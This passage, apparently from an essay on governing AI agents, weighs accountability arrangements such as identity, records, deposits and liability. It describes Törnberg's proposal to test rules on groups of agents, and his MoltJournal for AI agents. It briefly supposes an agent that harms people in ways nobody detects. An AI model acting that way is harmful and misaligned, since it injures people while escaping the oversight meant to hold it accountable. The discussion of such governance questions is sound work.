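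Arrangements for identity, records, deposits and liability therefore have a stronger basis than those that rely on belief or loyalty. They can put pressure on owners and developers even if the agents are indifferent to punishment. But they would do little about an agent that harms people in ways nobody detects. Among humans, conscience and belief in gods solved that problem, to the extent that anything did.

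Törnberg argues that principles taken from human institutions are only a starting point, and that researchers should give matched groups of agents different rules and compare the results. They could then count the failures, which historians cannot do. He has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that requires those who want to publish to review as well, and records every decision in a public log. He reports no results from it yet. Such experiments could show which rules keep agents honest with one another, but they would need human participants to show whether agents and people treat each other fairly.
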